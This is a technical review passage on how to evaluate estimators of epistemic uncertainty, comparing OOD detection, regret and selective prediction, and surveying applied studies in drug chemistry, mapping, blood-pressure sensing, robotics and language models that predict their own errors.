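Most datasets have one label per input, which is not enough to show how much of a model's error on that input was avoidable. Researchers therefore compare estimators of epistemic uncertainty with substitute tests. The most common is OOD detection, in which they mix familiar images with images from another source and check whether the second group gets higher estimates. An estimator trained on unfamiliar examples may have an advantage in this test, even if it is no better at finding the model's mistakes. The two abilities do not always go together. On images of house numbers, DEUP tied with an ensemble at detection but ranked the images by loss more accurately.

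### The best score for each test

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues work out which score would do best on each test if one knew everything about the data.

| Test | Goal | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones | p_ood(x) / p_id(x) |
| Active learning | Find the label that lowers overall error most | Expected error reduction |
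| Selective prediction | Withhold predictions with a large error | Risk, R(f, x) |
| Regret | Withhold predictions with a large avoidable error | Excess risk, ER(f, x) |

For OOD detection, p_id(x) is how common an input x is in the familiar data, and p_ood(x) is how common it is in the unfamiliar data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) catches the most unfamiliar inputs for any given rate of false alarms. If one kind of X-ray makes up 1% of the first hospital's images and 20% of the second's, its ratio is 20. This ratio is the importance weight, with the OOD data in place of the deployment data. It does not depend on the labels or the main predictor, so the ideal OOD score is the same however accurate the classifier is.

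In active learning, the best choice of a single label is the input with the largest expected error reduction:

EER(x) = R̄(D) − E_y[ R̄(D ∪ {(x, y)}) ]

Here R̄(D) is the average risk, over all test inputs, of a model trained on the dataset D, and E_y averages over the labels that x might receive. An input can have a high excess risk but an expected error reduction near zero if the test data contains nothing like it. Computing the score exactly requires retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label, which is impractical for neural networks. Some researchers instead look for the label that would reveal most about the model's parameters. The standard entropy formula for disagreement is the best score for that goal.

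In the other two tests, the model may decline to answer. Selective prediction counts all the error on the answers it does give, while the regret test counts only the excess risk. To score an estimator on regret, one accepts inputs one at a time, starting with the least uncertain, and records the average excess risk of those accepted so far. One then takes the mean of these averages and rescales it so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Suppose four images have excess risks of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and an estimator swaps the first two. The averages are 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.1125. A perfect order would give 0.0875 and a random one 0.2, so the estimator scores 0.22.

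Paplhám and colleagues illustrated the differences with a one-dimensional curve that oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and has very noisy outcomes on the right. Around x = 0.4, they cut the density of training data to 2% of normal. They fitted a Bayesian regression to 50 points, calculated the best score for each test exactly, and selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores.

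Selective prediction rejected the noisy region, the regret test rejected places where the fitted curve was wrong, and OOD detection rejected places with little training data. We measured the overlap between the inputs chosen for two tests as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 26% for selective prediction and regret, at most 1% for selective prediction and any test other than regret, and at most 35% for the remaining pairs. The regression could represent the true curve and every score was exact, so the tests would disagree even about a perfect estimator.

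### Measuring regret with repeated labels

Measuring excess risk on real images requires the true probability of each label, which Paplhám and colleagues approximate with the answers of many people. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the excess risk is 0.29 under log loss.

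People's answers are an imperfect reference too, because people can agree on a wrong answer. If radiologists all miss the same faint tumour, a classifier that makes the correct diagnosis would be counted as wrong. But the measure does include error from misspecification, as Lahlou and colleagues' definition does, because it compares the classifier with people's answers rather than with the best model of its own type.

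The researchers tested 14 methods, including ensembles, dropout, other Bayesian approximations and networks that output Dirichlet distributions. Besides CIFAR-10H, they used the eight DCIC image collections, which cover subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which people guessed ages from photographs of faces. The table shows the rank correlation between two tests' rankings of the methods. The DCIC column gives the median over the five collections where the regret ranking was stable across training runs.

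| Tests compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near OOD detection | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Regret and far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Far OOD detection and active learning | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret in two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

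With so few methods, a correlation below about 0.5 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the individual values are rough. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the tests' disagreement on CIFAR-10H, because each test gave nearly the same ranking when the researchers repeated the training.

Some methods ranked very differently depending on the test. On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble of five networks came first in near OOD detection and active learning but eighth in regret. DDU, which scores an image by how unusual the network's internal representation of it is, had the best average OOD detection on the DCIC collections (AUROC 0.92). On the same collections, with networks trained on the full range of people's answers, it came fourteenth of 15 methods in regret, with a score of 0.95, barely better than random. An estimator can therefore be very good at recognising unfamiliar images but offer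 almost no help in finding avoidable errors on familiar ones.

A good regret score does not guarantee a good model either. Evidential networks, which output Dirichlet distributions, were best at ordering the CIFAR-10H images by regret (0.15), but their predictions had more regret overall than those of any other method. Their rank also depended on the loss, falling to thirteenth under the Brier loss, a squared-error loss for probabilities. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark and software library, reports that evidential models were among the worst at far OOD detection on ImageNet and cites this as evidence that they represent epistemic uncertainty poorly.

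None of the 14 methods trains a separate error predictor, so the study does not show how DEUP would rank. However, Paplhám and colleagues also let learners choose images by their true excess risk, which tests what a perfect version of DEUP would achieve in active learning. With one label per training image, choosing by true excess risk did worse than random choice on six of seven DCIC collections. Across both kinds of training label, standard scores such as the entropy of the prediction beat it in 79 of 81 comparisons. It did beat random choice on the faces. Excess risk ignores how a label changes the model's predictions at other inputs.

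### Combining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Selective prediction and the regret test are two ends of a range. A hospital might want its program to answer as many cases as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of its answers below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best rule accepts an input when

(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · ER(f, x) ≤ τ

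for some λ between ½ and 1 and some threshold τ. With λ = ½, the rule uses the total risk, and with λ = 1, it uses the excess risk alone.

The weighted sum comes from assigning a penalty to each limit. Let a be the penalty per unit of risk and b the penalty per unit of regret. Accepting an input then adds a total penalty of a · R(f, x) + b · ER(f, x). Since the risk is A(x) + ER(f, x), this total equals a · A(x) + (a + b) · ER(f, x). Dividing by 2a + b gives the rule above, with λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). The excess risk never gets less weight than the noise, because it counts towards both limits.

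Suppose people are evenly split between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.69 and the excess risk is zero. Everyone calls a second image a cat, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. But the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the excess risk is 0.60. With λ = ½, the scores are 0.35 and 0.30, so the program should withhold the first answer before the second. If λ is above about 0.54, the order reverses.

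A doctor who wants to avoid any wrong diagnosis needs the total risk, which an error predictor estimates directly. If the withheld images go to a better reader, excess risk is more useful, because no reader can diagnose the disease from an image too blurred to show it. Subtracting noise, as DEUP does, therefore helps when choosing which images to refer to a better reader, but hurts when the goal is to avoid all wrong diagnoses.

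Current datasets rarely show whether separate estimates of noise and ignorance help, because risk and excess risk usually rank images similarly. The two rankings differed more on two DCIC datasets, one of pigs and one of trees. Even there, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was a median of only 4% and 9% closer to the optimal trade-offs than the method's best single estimate.

### Specialised estimators and correlated estimates

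An earlier comparison had also found that the best method depends on the test. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) evaluated 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet. Its OOD detection test on ImageNet used photographs distorted at the second of five levels of severity. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images, did best on this test. It was also the only method tuned to detect distortions of that severity, and it lost its advantage at the third level. On ordinary images, it was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

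The benchmark included a loss predictor similar to Yoo and Kweon's, trained without separate validation data. The predictor ranked eighth of 18 in OOD detection but seventeenth at separating right answers from wrong ones, the task closest to what it was trained for. Most methods had similar scores on that task, so the low rank reflects a small difference. Still, the result doesn't support learning from in-sample errors.

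Mucsányi and colleagues also checked whether standard formulas separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce both. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, which makes epistemic uncertainty higher for them too. They estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas.

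Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated as well. On CIFAR-10H, true aleatoric uncertainty and true excess risk had a rank correlation of 0.87, close to the 0.88 or more that the 2024 benchmark found on CIFAR-10 for 11 of 12 methods. The reply is convincing for CIFAR-10, though the two studies used different networks. It is untested on ImageNet, where nobody has measured the true excess risk. The figure of 0.45 is also uncertain, because it relies on the models' own epistemic estimates, whose errors could hide part of the real correlation. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that the formulas have failed, but the small gains from combining two estimates suggest that current methods do not separate the two quantities well.

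Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5 for nine of 13 tasks. Under stronger distortion, the estimates got worse at identifying wrong answers on CIFAR-10 but stayed almost as good on ImageNet, even when accuracy fell below 25%. Much of the evidence for DEUP and the regret comparison comes from CIFAR-10.

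### When more familiar data makes detection worse

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained only on familiar classes often lacks the information to recognise others. The researchers trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned no features that separate dogs from cats, so a distance-based score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Using uncertain predictions to detect OOD images has a different problem, because familiar images can be ambiguous and produce uncertain predictions too. The AUROC was only about 0.6 for separating OOD images from ImageNet photographs that fit several labels.

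They also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for this task. As a Bayesian model is trained on more ID data, its uncertainty about its parameters shrinks, and its epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs. To illustrate, they fitted a Bayesian final layer to a network's features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a model with no uncertainty about its parameters.

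This argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every parameter. That assumption fails in Young's example of the two input types, because type 0 data contain no information about the hidden bit. But if the same parameters govern predictions for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a model can become certain about inputs it has never seen. Whether that certainty is a mistake depends on the outcomes for those inputs, which OOD detection does not measure.

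Li and colleagues found a further problem with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. It improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it reduced accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on shifted images whose correct labels had not changed. On a benchmark that measures only detection, the classifier would appear to have improved even though it makes more mistakes.

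### Mildly and severely unfamiliar images

The result of an OOD test also depends on which unfamiliar images it includes. Kotelevskii and Panov distinguish "soft" OOD images, such as blurred photographs of known classes, from "hard" ones that belong to no known class. Their estimate of excess risk did better than the aleatoric estimate on blurred CIFAR-100 photographs and worse on house numbers (see the theory section). The pattern was the same for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the differences were smaller. The excess risk estimate scored 0.88 against the aleatoric estimate's 0.84 on blurred photographs, and 0.93 against 0.95 on house numbers.

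In eight comparisons, total risk was never more than about 0.03 below the better of the two, so Kotelevskii and Panov call it a safe choice when the kind of data is unknown. For an error predictor, this would mean using its output without subtracting noise. But their estimates came from ensembles, so the advice may not apply to a predictor trained on recorded errors.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* also found that the best measure depended on the test. The measure of disagreement based on zero-one loss needed the fewest labels in active learning, but it was weaker at OOD detection because it ignores disagreement that does not change the most likely class. The usual entropy formula detected unfamiliar images best, although the paper warns that this could change with the type of shift.

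### The case for OOD detection

OOD detection remains popular partly because it requires no labels for the unfamiliar images, whereas measuring regret takes several labels per image. The basic idea is also reasonable. *probly* describes an input from a distribution the model has never seen as the prototypical case of ignorance, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues that models need to recognise such inputs and respond cautiously.

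For some inputs, detection is the right goal. If someone gives the chest X-ray program an image of a foot, the program should reject it, even though the excess risk is undefined for that image. A test of regret on ordinary chest X-rays would not show whether the program can reject such images.

The defence is weaker when the unfamiliar inputs have correct answers. A classifier may be right about most images from a new scanner, and a detector that flags all of them would score perfectly while making the program useless at a hospital with that scanner. One remedy is to test both abilities together, counting as errors both wrong answers on familiar images and any answer on an out-of-scope image. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best scoring function for this combined task no longer depends on the density ratio alone.

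The X-ray developers could label a few hundred images from the second hospital and check how well the estimates rank the program's actual losses. One label per image is enough because this check measures total risk. To decide which images to send to a better reader, they would need several independent readings of each image. If they compare an estimator trained on ID errors with one trained on distorted images, they should test both on real images from the second hospital and on distortions that neither has seen. Otherwise the estimator trained on distorted images could score better for the same reason as the Mahalanobis method.

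## Applied studies in chemistry, mapping, medicine and robotics

Most of the benchmarks so far use small photographs, with unfamiliar examples that are artificial or taken from other datasets. In applied fields, unfamiliar inputs are routine. Chemists predict the properties of molecules nobody has made yet, mapmakers predict conditions where nobody has taken measurements, and medical devices and robots are used on people and in places that supplied no training data. These fields differ in how much researchers know about such inputs in advance, and therefore in which errors an uncertainty estimator can be trained on.

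### Error models for molecules

Drug companies use models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. In 2012 Robert Sheridan, a chemist at Merck, described a way to estimate such a model's error on a given molecule. His models were random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. He recorded their errors in cross-validation and sorted the errors into bins by three properties: the molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule, the spread of predictions among the trees, and the predicted activity. He used the typical error in each bin as the estimate for any new molecule that fell into it.

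Binning becomes impractical as the number of properties grows. With ten bins per property, three properties need 1,000 bins and seven need ten million. Sheridan (2013), in *Using random forest to model the domain applicability of another random forest*, therefore trained a second random forest to predict the first one's errors. He tried seven properties on ten datasets. Where a useful error model was possible, it needed only two properties, the spread among the trees' predictions and the predicted activity.

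This error model works much like DEUP, which appeared eight years later. Both use an ensemble's spread as an input to an error predictor instead of as the final estimate, although Sheridan did not subtract noise.

The best inputs depend on the training data. Sheridan's *The Relative Importance of Domain Applicability Metrics for Estimating Prediction Errors* (2015) reports that when all the molecules belonged to one chemical series, the spread among the trees' predictions explained less of the error and similarity to the nearest training molecule explained more. It recommends adding similarity as an input unless the average similarity between pairs of training molecules is below 0.5. Spread can also fail on large datasets. *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2018) reports that spread missed large errors in predicted melting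 points, and proposes a measure based on similarity instead.

Sheridan's errors were ID because they came from cross-validation on the training molecules, but in his 2012 paper they predicted the size of the errors on compounds tested after the model was built. This is possibly because a company's collection is varied enough for cross-validation to include some molecules unlike the rest. The error model could then learn how error grows as similarity falls or spread rises, and apply that to new compounds. It would learn much less about other chemical series from a collection with only one.

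### DEUP on drug combinations

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on 1,385 pairs of cancer drugs. A network predicted how strongly each pair would act on one line of cancer cells. They split the pairs into 40% for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. They trained the main predictor on half of the training pairs, about 277, and recorded its errors on the other half. A single network produced both the prediction and the uncertainty, but the researchers updated only the uncertainty output on the second half, so those errors stayed out-of-sample.

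The table shows how well each method's uncertainty correlated with the actual errors, how many test results fell inside its 68% intervals, and how wide the intervals were. The ensemble had three networks.

| Method | Correlation with errors | Coverage of 68% intervals | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.14 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.30 | 10.8% | 3.4 |
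| DEUP | 0.47 | 36.1% | 13.1 |

DEUP's intervals were almost four times as wide as the ensemble's and still far too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed with a spread proportional to the estimates, DEUP's intervals would need to be about 2.1 times as wide to reach 68% coverage, and the ensemble's about 7.4 times. DEUP was much less overconfident than the alternatives, but its intervals still needed recalibrating before use.

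The correlations are not fully comparable, because they depend on how much a method's estimates vary. DUE gave nearly the same uncertainty to every pair, so its correlation could have reached only about 0.15 even if its estimates had been correct. The limit was 0.63 for DEUP and 0.59 for the ensemble, so comparing those two is fair.

The test used an ordinary held-out split, so a drug in a test pair could also appear in training pairs with other partners. The result supports learning from held-out ID errors when the new cases are also ID, but it doesn't show how well DEUP would do on an unfamiliar class of drugs.

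### Splitting by time and by structure

The way chemists split their data affects which errors they record. Sheridan compared three kinds of split in *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction* (2013). A random split made models look better than they later proved to be on new compounds. This is unsurprising because chemists make many close variants of a promising molecule, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Holding out whole structural classes made models look worse than they were. Training on older compounds and testing on newer ones gave the most accurate estimate.

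A time split requires measurement dates, which public databases usually lack. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, used AstraZeneca's internal records of 15 laboratory tests, each covering between 5,082 and 92,161 compounds. They divided each test's history into five periods, trained classifiers on one, two or three of them, calibrated on the next period and evaluated on the one after that. The calibration errors were newer than the training data but older than the test data, which is the closest match to the test errors a company can get without waiting for new results.

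Data from tests for activity against a particular disease target shifted more over time than data from general tests, such as those for solubility or toxicity. The researchers attribute this to projects trying one chemical series after another. Either an ensemble of 25 networks or a Bayesian network gave the best-calibrated probabilities on seven of the eight general tests, but a single ordinary network was as well calibrated as the ensemble on five of the seven target-specific tests. The ensemble's advantage was therefore smaller on the tests whose data shifted more, though those datasets were also generally smaller.

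Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested the choice of errors by changing only the calibration set. Their model predicted lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The 832 test molecules had scaffolds, or core structures, that occurred nowhere else in the data. The researchers calibrated 90% conformal intervals once on 441 held-out molecules with familiar scaffolds and once on 428 with new ones.

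With familiar scaffolds, the intervals covered only 84.1% of the test outcomes, but with new scaffolds they covered 90.4%. The difference came from widening every interval by about 0.2 on each side, where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.2.

On the second dataset, where the task was to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, calibration on familiar scaffolds led to too much coverage instead of too little (94.5%, compared with 90.1% when calibrated on new scaffolds). Both figures leave out a rule that inflated them. By several measures, the model's probabilities were also better on the new scaffolds than on a random test set, so unfamiliar molecules were not harder here. Widening the intervals as a precaution would have made them less useful.

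Calibrating on new scaffolds did not improve the ranking of molecules by uncertainty, because this form of conformal prediction adds the same amount to every interval. For lipophilicity, interval widths were more closely related to the variation in outcomes among similar training molecules (rank correlation 0.31) than to the molecule's novelty (0.18). The actual errors were more closely related to novelty (0.22) than to that variation (0.16). An error predictor with novelty as an input could in principle correct this mismatch, but Srivastava and Kassetty did not train one.

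The ranking mattered in choosing which 124 of the 832 molecules to test further. When the researchers chose those with the highest predicted lipophilicity, 61.5% were hits. When they first discarded the fifth of the molecules with the widest intervals, the figure fell to 59.1%. Calibration on new scaffolds did help to limit false hits. The researchers used another conformal method to select molecules, aiming to keep the expected share of false hits below 20%. The share was 30.3% after calibration on familiar scaffolds and consistent with the limit after calibration on new ones.

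Intervals calibrated on drugs with new scaffolds would probably be too narrow for new proteins. *Beyond Random Splits* (2026) compares 12 model designs that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Their average error was 0.950 when the drugs' scaffolds were new, 1.299 (36.7% higher) when the proteins were new, and 1.321 when both were new. If only the mix of outcomes has changed, chemists may not need new labels. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) improves coverage by weighting the recorded errors according to an estimate of the new mix.

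### Maps and the distance to the nearest sample

Mapmakers predict quantities such as soil carbon or forest biomass from inputs like elevation, temperature and satellite images. They know these inputs in advance for every point on the map, but they know the outcomes only at places someone has visited to measure them. These places are often close together, near roads or research stations.

In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma use the known inputs to mark where a model's cross-validation error can be trusted. They compute a dissimilarity index for each point, based on its distance from the nearest training point. They measure this distance between input values rather than on the ground, and give more weight to the inputs that matter most to the model. A mountain 20 kilometres from the samples may therefore be more dissimilar to them than a plain 500 kilometres away.

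Meyer and Pebesma then compute the same index for the training points, comparing each with points from other cross-validation folds, and use the 95th percentile as a threshold. Points below the threshold form the "area of applicability". In simulations, the model's error inside this area was similar to its cross-validation error, but the cross-validation error did not apply outside it. The method thus uses ID errors only within this area and does not estimate the error elsewhere.

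The error estimate depends on the method of cross-validation. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 1 at places near a sample and 4 at places far from one, and that 20% of the map is far from any sample. The true average error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the samples are clustered, random cross-validation almost always tests the model near another sample and gives an estimate of about 1. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole regions or removes the neighbours of each test point, so it tests the model only far from its training data and gives an estimate of about 4.

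Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a compromise in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for map validation*. They hold out one sample at a time and remove some of its neighbours, so that the distances from test points to training points have the same distribution as the distances from the map's points to the samples. In the example, 20% of the tests would be far from the training data, and the estimate would be 1.6. In their simulations, ordinary cross-validation worked for randomly placed samples. Removing all near neighbours worked for maps of entirely new areas but generally overestimated the error of maps that filled gaps between samples. Distance matching was reliable in every scenario they simulated.

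In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject spatial cross-validation altogether. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over all points on the map, and argue that an average over a known population should be estimated from a random sample of it. If researchers choose new places at random and measure the outcomes there, the average error at those places is an unbiased estimate, however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other. In the example, random selection alone would put about 20% of the new places far from the training samples.

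In a test on maps of forest biomass, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. When the samples were strongly clustered, both methods were misleading, though ordinary cross-validation was still less so.

Both sides want errors that represent the places where people will use the map, but they disagree about whether existing samples can provide them. Distance matching requires no new fieldwork, but it assumes that distance accounts for what makes some places harder to predict. If the distant fifth of the map is also mountainous and every sample comes from a plain, rearranging the samples won't reveal the error in the mountains. A random sample avoids this assumption but requires new fieldwork, which may be very expensive in a remote forest.

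The random sample also has a narrower use than the area of applicability. An average error of 1.6 describes the whole map, so a forester can't use it to decide whether to trust the map in a particular valley. That would require relating the errors in the sample to the inputs, as an error predictor does. The randomly chosen places would be good training data for such a predictor.

### Blood pressure from a light sensor

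A neural network can estimate blood pressure without a cuff from a pulse recording made by a light sensor on the skin. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, trained such networks on recordings from 1,158 people. They recalibrated the uncertainty estimates using only in-distribution errors, from 45 other people in the same source, then tested them on four external datasets (BCG, Sensors, UCI and PPGBP).

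They scored prediction intervals with the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the true value lies outside it, so lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 if the true pressure is 120 and 440 if it is 150.

The table gives the median scores of 95% intervals for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), before and after conformal recalibration. One kind of network predicted both the pressure and a variance, while the other predicted only the pressure and got its uncertainty from the spread of repeated predictions with dropout.

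| Test data | Predicted variance, before | Predicted variance, after | Dropout spread, before | Dropout spread, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 98 | 79 | 466 | 81 |
| BCG | 137 | 89 | 378 | 81 |
| Sensors | 272 | 139 | 652 | 124 |
| UCI | 254 | 152 | 825 | 174 |
| PPGBP | 193 | 150 | 773 | 126 |

Recalibration on familiar people helped on every external dataset in the table, and it was essential for the networks that used only dropout. Their spread on familiar people was about 1 mmHg, while their average error was 12.5 mmHg. Most of the problem was therefore the scale of the spread, and correcting it also helped on new datasets.

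The correction did not remove the effect of the shift. On three of the four external datasets, the recalibrated scores were still about 1.5 to 2 times as high as on familiar data. The exception was BCG, whose average blood pressure was closest to that of the training data. For the networks with dropout, the average error was 68% higher on UCI than on familiar people, but the spread was only 20% higher, and multiplying the spread by a constant cannot make up for that difference.

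Average systolic pressure was 115 mmHg in the training data and 134 mmHg in Sensors. If the networks predict pressures close to those they were trained on, many of their predictions for Sensors patients will be too low. Recalibration can widen the intervals but does not move their centres, so a few cuff readings from the new patients might help more than better uncertainty estimates.

For ensembles without a predicted variance, two of the three recalibration methods made some intervals substantially worse on PPGBP. The researchers conclude that the benefit of recalibration depends on whether the relation between estimated uncertainty and error stays the same in the new data. They used all the external data for testing, so the study doesn't show how much better recalibration on local patients would have worked.

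### Robots that look for objects

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, crossed several calibration sets with several test sets. In visual grounding, a robot receives an instruction such as "pick up the disinfectant" and must find the object in its camera image. The researchers used existing vision-language models for this task and estimated the models' uncertainty without access to their internal workings.

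For each candidate object, the estimator looks up similar cases in a labelled calibration set and checks how often the model was right about them. A case's weight depends on three distances from the new one, which compare the text, the images, and the text with the image:

weight = exp(−10 · d₁) · exp(−10 · d₂) · exp(−10 · d₃)

A case with distances of 0.1 each has a weight of 0.05. If the distances are 0.5 each, the weight is 0.0000003, so 10,000 such cases would total only 0.003. The estimator adds these weights to a starting assumption that counts as one case. When nothing in the calibration set resembles the new input, the estimate therefore stays close to the starting assumption, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is high.

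The table shows results for Molmo, a model that points at the object it chooses. RefCOCO and RefCOCOg contain everyday photographs, RoboRefIt contains cluttered indoor scenes for robots, and VG3000 contains varied photographs. Each cell gives the percentage of objects found, followed by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well the estimates separate right candidates from wrong ones. Higher values are better for both.

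| Test set | No estimator | Calibrated on RefCOCO | Calibrated on RefCOCOg | Calibrated on RoboRefIt | Calibrated on VG3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO A | 78.3 / 69.5 | 79.6 / 80.9 | 79.5 / 77.3 | 77.5 / 69.3 | 79.2 / 74.8 |
| RefCOCO B | 67.7 / 41.5 | 70.2 / 57.2 | 69.6 / 57.9 | 68.8 / 44.9 | 69.5 / 51.1 |
| RefCOCOg | 66.1 / 46.8 | 69.7 / 59.5 | 69.5 / 59.6 | 65.5 / 46.8 | 69.0 / 55.9 |
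| RoboRefIt A | 66.9 / 44.4 | 68.1 / 53.2 | 67.6 / 52.0 | 69.1 / 66.6 | 68.2 / 58.8 |
| RoboRefIt B | 66.9 / 49.4 | 68.7 / 55.7 | 67.7 / 54.2 | 71.3 / 67.1 | 70.5 / 63.1 |

Matched calibration sets usually did best. On the first RoboRefIt test set, matched cases raised the AUPRC from 44.4 to 66.6, while RefCOCO cases raised it to 53.2. In the two exceptions, the differences were tiny, and the calibration cases came from RefCOCO when the test set was RefCOCOg, or the reverse.

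Mismatched calibration sets did little harm. Only two combinations did worse than using no estimator, both with RoboRefIt as the calibration set, and the larger loss was 0.8 percentage points. VG3000 matched none of the test sets but still beat using no estimator in every case, so a varied set like it is a reasonable substitute for a matched one when nobody knows where the robot will work.

The table measures only ranking and accuracy, not whether the stated probabilities were still calibrated after a mismatch, and calibration was what got worse in the lipophilicity study. The low risk may also be specific to this design, which ignores distant cases. An estimator that fits one global correction, such as a temperature, lacks this protection, as the tests on cloudy satellite images showed.

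### What each field could observe

Mapmakers have the inputs for the whole map, so they can calculate how much those inputs differ from their samples and rearrange or reweight the old errors to match, much as importance weighting does. Chemists don't know which molecules their colleagues will propose next year, but results keep arriving in chronological order, so they can always learn from the most recent errors. They can also pay to test a few hundred molecules from a new series.

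When a company sells a blood pressure sensor, it has no recordings or true pressures from its future users. It has only ID errors and public datasets from other places, and the blood pressure study suggests that these are better for correcting the scale of the uncertainty than for preparing it for a new population. Labels become easy to collect soon after the sale, because each user can take a few cuff readings.

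Robots can also obtain labels during use. In tests on a real robot, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the estimator only on public datasets, and the robot asked a person when it was unsure which object to take. Each answer settled the immediate task and also provided a labelled example from the robot's actual surroundings, the kind of data that gave the best results in the table.

When researchers don't have outcomes for unfamiliar inputs, they often use disagreement between models to estimate uncertainty. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, compared an ensemble with dropout and two Bayesian methods for networks that model turbulent flow. Outside the range of the training data, the ensemble had the best log-likelihood in both of their tests. They could check this because their networks imitated a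 known formula, which gives the right answer at any input. They could also have used the formula to record errors on unfamiliar inputs with little effort, and trained an error predictor on them. Ensembles are most attractive when each new answer requires an expensive simulation or experiment, but that is also when their estimates are hardest to check.

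## Studies of language models that predict their own errors

Developers can easily record a language model's errors by sampling its answers to questions with known answers and marking each one right or wrong, either by comparing text or by using another model as a judge. They then train an error predictor to give the probability that an answer is right. The predictor can be a probe, which is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). It can also be an extra output on the model, the model itself trained to state its confidence, or a separate model that takes the question and answer as input. In each case, the choice of questions determines which errors the predictor learns from.

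The developers must also decide whether to predict before or after the model answers. Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate the two targets. Let μ be the share of attempts that are right, C the result of one attempt (1 or 0), and s a confidence given before the attempt. Then

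E[ (s − C)² ] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

If the model answers a question correctly on 60% of attempts, the best confidence is 0.6, which still has an expected squared error of 0.24. This has the same form as the split of risk into excess risk and noise, but here the noise comes from the model's own sampling, so developers can measure it by asking the same question repeatedly. Once the model has answered, the target is whether that particular answer is right.

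### P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an early predictor of a language model's own errors. They called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output to the language model and trained the whole model to predict these labels from the question alone.

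They then tested the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on other tasks. For comparison, they trained a second version on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, story completion and writing Python functions. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, followed by the Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better). Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
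|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
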